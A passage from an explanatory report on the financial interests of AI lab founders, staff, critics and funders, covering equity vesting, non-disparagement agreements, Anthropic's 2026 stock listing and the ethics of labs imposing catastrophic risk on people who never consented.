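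All these accounts come from people who chose to speak. SMARTmania reports that Palisade Research, a nonprofit that broadly agrees with Coxon, filmed interviews with 22 current and former lab employees and had released 12 of them. Palisade admits that it found the interviewees through its own contacts and that safety teams are over-represented. People who think their lab does harm are also more likely to leave, so opinions differ between those who stay and those who go. Counting resignations or contented employees therefore can't replace a survey.

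### How equity works

AI labs pay researchers partly in equity, meaning shares or rights to acquire them. The company grants a fixed amount when someone joins, and the employee earns it gradually, or "vests" it, typically over four years. Many companies also set a cliff, a minimum period before anything vests. Suppose a researcher receives 48,000 shares over four years with a six-month cliff. She owns none until six months have passed, when 6,000 vest, and she owns 24,000 after two years. If she leaves then, she keeps those and loses the rest.

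Unvested equity therefore gives employees a reason to stay, while vested equity gives them a stake in the company's success even after they leave. Coxon told Mills that equity at Anthropic starts to vest after six months. He left two months before that, so he kept none and, as he pointed out, gains nothing if Anthropic's share price rises. He still owns equity in OpenAI, so in principle he could profit by damaging Anthropic to OpenAI's benefit. But he criticised OpenAI at least as harshly, and a general slowdown might cost him money.

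Zarkesh stayed for nearly two years, so some of his equity should have vested. Anthropic was worth about $18 billion in early 2024 and more than $1 trillion when it listed, so even a modest grant from 2024 would now be valuable. If he has kept his shares, his letter goes against his financial interest, although one letter is unlikely to move the price much.

OpenAI once used vested equity to discourage criticism. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company asked departing employees to sign a lasting promise not to disparage it, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left over safety concerns, refused to sign, even though he expected to give up equity worth about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

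Altman said he was embarrassed, that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that contained the provision and had his signature. OpenAI dropped the terms, released most former employees from their promises and let Kokotajlo keep his equity. People who left before then had a strong reason to keep quiet, so their silence is poor evidence that they were satisfied.

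Anthropic had a milder version of the same problem. In July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements had forbidden disparagement, and said it would not enforce those clauses. The agreements covered severance pay, which Anthropic had no duty to offer, so employees who refused to sign gave up less than those at OpenAI.

Competition for staff may be loosening these ties. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had abolished its six-month vesting cliff for new employees. A researcher who changes her mind after a few months there can now leave with some equity.

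### Who owns the labs

Anthropic's filings for its November 2026 stock market listing show that each of its seven co-founders held about 240 million shares, together roughly 10 percent of the company (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*). Each sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*), worth about $280 million at the offering price of $83. Each kept more than 98 percent of their holdings, worth almost $20 billion at that price before taxes and the cost of exercising options. The shares opened at $111.50 on the first day.

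Dina (2026) notes in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that other staff could sell up to a tenth of their holdings that day. Most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days to sell the bulk of their shares, and the founders up to a year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Until then, many employees have most of their wealth in a single company's shares, and bad publicity or a long pause in development could reduce the share price.

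The table compares the ownership of four labs.

| Lab | Who gains when its value rises | Listing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders, staff, and investors that include Amazon and Google | November 2026 |
| OpenAI | Its nonprofit (26 percent after the restructuring of October 2025), Microsoft (about 27 percent), staff and other investors | In preparation, probably for 2027 |
| Google DeepMind | The shareholders of Google's parent company, Alphabet, including staff who are paid partly in shares | Google listed in 2004 |
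| xAI | The shareholders of SpaceX, above all Elon Musk | SpaceX listed in June 2026 |

Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he owned no equity in OpenAI, and the 2025 restructuring gave him none. But he has invested in companies that do business with OpenAI, including Reddit, and most of his influence comes from OpenAI's success. Current and former employees have gained more directly, selling $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025 at a price that valued the company at $500 billion.

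Some investors own parts of several rivals. Amazon and Google each hold more than $100 billion of Anthropic at the offering price, and The Tech Portal lists Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia among six companies that bought another $26 billion of its shares privately. Google therefore recovers a little of what it loses when Anthropic beats it. In Armstrong's model, this would lower enmity and make the race safer, although the people who run Google's AI research may care more about winning than Alphabet's shareholders do. Nvidia sells chips to almost every lab, so it profits when they all spend more, regardless of which lab leads.

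The founders have also promised to give away much of their wealth. Mint's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut* reports that each of Anthropic's seven co-founders has pledged 80 percent of their personal equity to philanthropy. Amodei has already moved 4.6 million shares into charitable funds, though he still votes them. Altman and Musk have both signed the Giving Pledge, a public but not legally binding promise to give away most of one's fortune.

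An Anthropic founder who keeps the pledge would still have about $4 billion at the offering price, so the pledge doesn't remove the personal stake. It does make greed a less convincing explanation, since few people would risk everyone's lives for another billion. But it also gives the founder an altruistic reason to want a higher share price, which would mean more money for good causes. Zarkesh worries that people can use altruism to justify speed, and a large charitable pledge strengthens that temptation.

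The filings also show how what Anthropic tells investors compares with what it tells the public. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company used its prospectus to present slowing down as something the whole industry must do together, and mentioned existential risk only briefly. He also takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless AI takes over the work of improving AI. Three weeks later, on the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that new systems were safe. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as saying that the company would not bend to business or political pressure.

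The prospectus is the more careful document because investors can sue if it is misleading, though lawyers also write prospectuses to protect the company. Anthropic's later conduct fits the speech better, since it postponed its next training run without waiting for its rivals. But it had already collected the investors' money by then, and a long delay while its share price was falling would be a harder test.

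### What a stake shows about a witness

A financial stake makes a witness's favourable testimony less informative and unfavourable testimony more so. Suppose a listener thinks a lab is equally likely to lower or raise the risk. A shareholder in the lab has a 90 percent chance of saying it lowers the risk if it does, and a 70 percent chance of saying so if it doesn't. If the shareholder says the lab lowers the risk, the listener's confidence in that claim should rise from 50 to only 56 percent, but if the shareholder says the lab raises the risk, confidence in that claim should rise from 50 to 75 percent. The figures are invented, but they show why Hubinger's admission that Anthropic lacks a plan should count for more than Amodei's claim that the company makes the industry safer.

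Some people suspect that the warnings are a form of advertising, because a technology that could end the world sounds powerful enough to be worth buying. Ghaffary notes that critics have often dismissed executives' predictions in this way, or as a bid for regulation that favours the largest firms. These motives may explain some of what executives say, but they explain less of what Hubinger and Marks say, since a company doesn't usually sell a product by having its own staff announce that they can't reliably control it.

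A person's stake in an argument has no bearing on whether it is correct. If a founder argues that safety researchers need access to new models, for example, critics can check which studies used them. Motives matter most for claims that outsiders can't check, such as Amodei's account of which practices his recruits described to other companies. They also matter for judgements that combine many uncertain considerations, such as any estimate of a lab's total effect on the world.

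Money can bias employees' judgement, and so can wanting to believe that their work does good. Zarkesh says he didn't see how much this wish had affected his own reasoning until he left. Someone who has resigned on principle has an opposing interest in believing that the resignation was right. According to SMARTmania, when an interviewer raised the subject of marketing, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her.

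Critics of the labs have interests too. A resignation can bring fame, or publicity for a new company that promises to be safer. Landymore raises that suspicion about departing researchers in general, though one of them, Sharma, said he hoped to study poetry. Palisade and similar nonprofits depend on donors who believe AI is dangerous, and writers on the subject gain readers when the danger seems close. The New York Times, which has reported extensively on the labs' troubles, is suing OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright, as its articles disclose.

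Rivals have the most obvious motives. Musk runs a competing lab and has sued OpenAI. Smaller companies that oppose an antitrust waiver for the leading labs hope to catch up. When OpenAI proposes a limit based on a measure on which it may do well, or Anthropic insists that safety requires it to be in first place, each is recommending a policy that would benefit it. Either could be right, so outsiders need to judge each policy on its merits.

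Funders are harder to classify, because several have financed both the labs and their critics. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to AI safety research, led Anthropic's $124 million first funding round in 2021. In 2023 he signed an open letter that asked every lab to pause training more powerful models for six months. Dustin Moskovitz, the main funder of Open Philanthropy, also invested in that round. A donor with such a stake profits if the lab succeeds and may become reluctant to fund research that finds the lab harmful, although Tallinn's signature shows that an investor can still support a pause.

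Holden Karnofsky has given one of the most detailed accounts of Anthropic's abandoned pledge. He used to run Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, a relationship he has publicly disclosed. The marriage gives his household one of the largest stakes in the company, so his favourable judgements need independent support. His admission that staff felt enormous pressure not to declare a model too dangerous needs less support, because it reflects badly on the company.

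The founders' pledges may affect critics more than past donations have. At the offering price, 80 percent of the seven founders' remaining shares comes to about $110 billion. Giving 1 percent of that to AI safety would provide more than 25 times what Open Philanthropy offered for technical safety research in 2025. Many organisations that study or criticise Anthropic could then hope for its founders' money. That hope could influence their work even if nobody threatens them, because researchers can guess which conclusions a future donor would dislike.

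### Taking a risk on behalf of everyone

If a lab wins the race, its shareholders receive the gains, but extinction would also kill people who own no shares and never agreed to the risk. The risk is an externality, and it also raises a moral question about what people may do to others for private gain.

Suppose that a new lab raises the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, which gives its founder an added one-in-a-thousand chance of death. When the US government decides which safety measures are worth their cost, it values preventing one death at roughly $13 million, which implies that a typical American would accept such a risk for about $13,000. The founder of a successful lab may receive $20 billion. Across the world's 8.2 billion people, the same risk amounts to 8.2 million expected deaths. If the company had to pay each person $1,000 for the risk, it would owe $8.2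 trillion, several times what Anthropic is worth.

Founders reply that the benefits of AI would also reach everyone. Amodei often mentions that his father died of a disease that later became curable, and he hopes AI will bring such cures sooner. This is a serious consideration, and it can be weighed against the risk in the same example. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI eventually prevented a tenth of those deaths, each month it arrived sooner would save half a million lives. The new lab would have to speed up its arrival by more than 16 months to outweigh the 8.2 million expected deaths. This comparison leaves out everyone who would have been born later, and including them would make extinction far worse.

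People impose small risks on strangers all the time, for example by driving. Driving is acceptable because drivers follow rules set by elected governments, carry insurance, and face much the same risks from others as they create. Frontier labs follow few binding rules on extreme risks, and nobody could pay compensation after an extinction. The risk also isn't mutual, because only a handful of people can create it.

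The experts in the Delphi study saw a similar imbalance. For most of the 24 risks, they rated AI users and the general public highly or extremely vulnerable, with minimal or moderate responsibility for prevention. They rated developers of general-purpose AI highly responsible and less vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues call this a moral hazard, because the companies best able to prevent the harm would suffer only part of it. They add that mandatory standards and liability correct much of the same imbalance in aviation and medicine.

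Anthropic's legal form offers only a partial remedy. It is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the public interest against profit, but only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty. A separate trust elects four of the seven directors, while the founders together hold 50.1 percent of the votes on other matters. These arrangements protect the company's mission from outside investors who want higher profits, but they give no vote to the other people whose lives are at stake. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) mentions a lawsuit in which advocacy groups allege that Anthropic and other developers knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm.

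The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* surveyed 111 people who work on national security, a group with more reason than most to value an American lead (Mauro 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). Respondents gave the risk they expected of a catastrophe, defined as at least 10 million deaths, and the highest risk they would accept. Of those who answered both questions, 61 percent expected a risk at or above their own limit.

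The AI Policy Institute polled 1,007 likely American voters in June 2026 for its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026). Most preferred measures for safe deployment to either a ban or no regulation. This doesn't mean that they consent to a 10 percent chance of extinction or want the labs to close. The poll also covered only the United States, though the danger would fall on every country.

The charge that a founder imposes risk on others for private gain holds only if the founder's lab raises the total risk. If the lab lowers it, the people who were never consulted are safer, and the founder's wealth is no more objectionable than a vaccine maker's. But the founder judges whether the lab lowers the risk, and is also one of the people who gain most from deciding that it does. A regulator or court with no shares in any lab would judge this better, and could also hear from people outside the industry.
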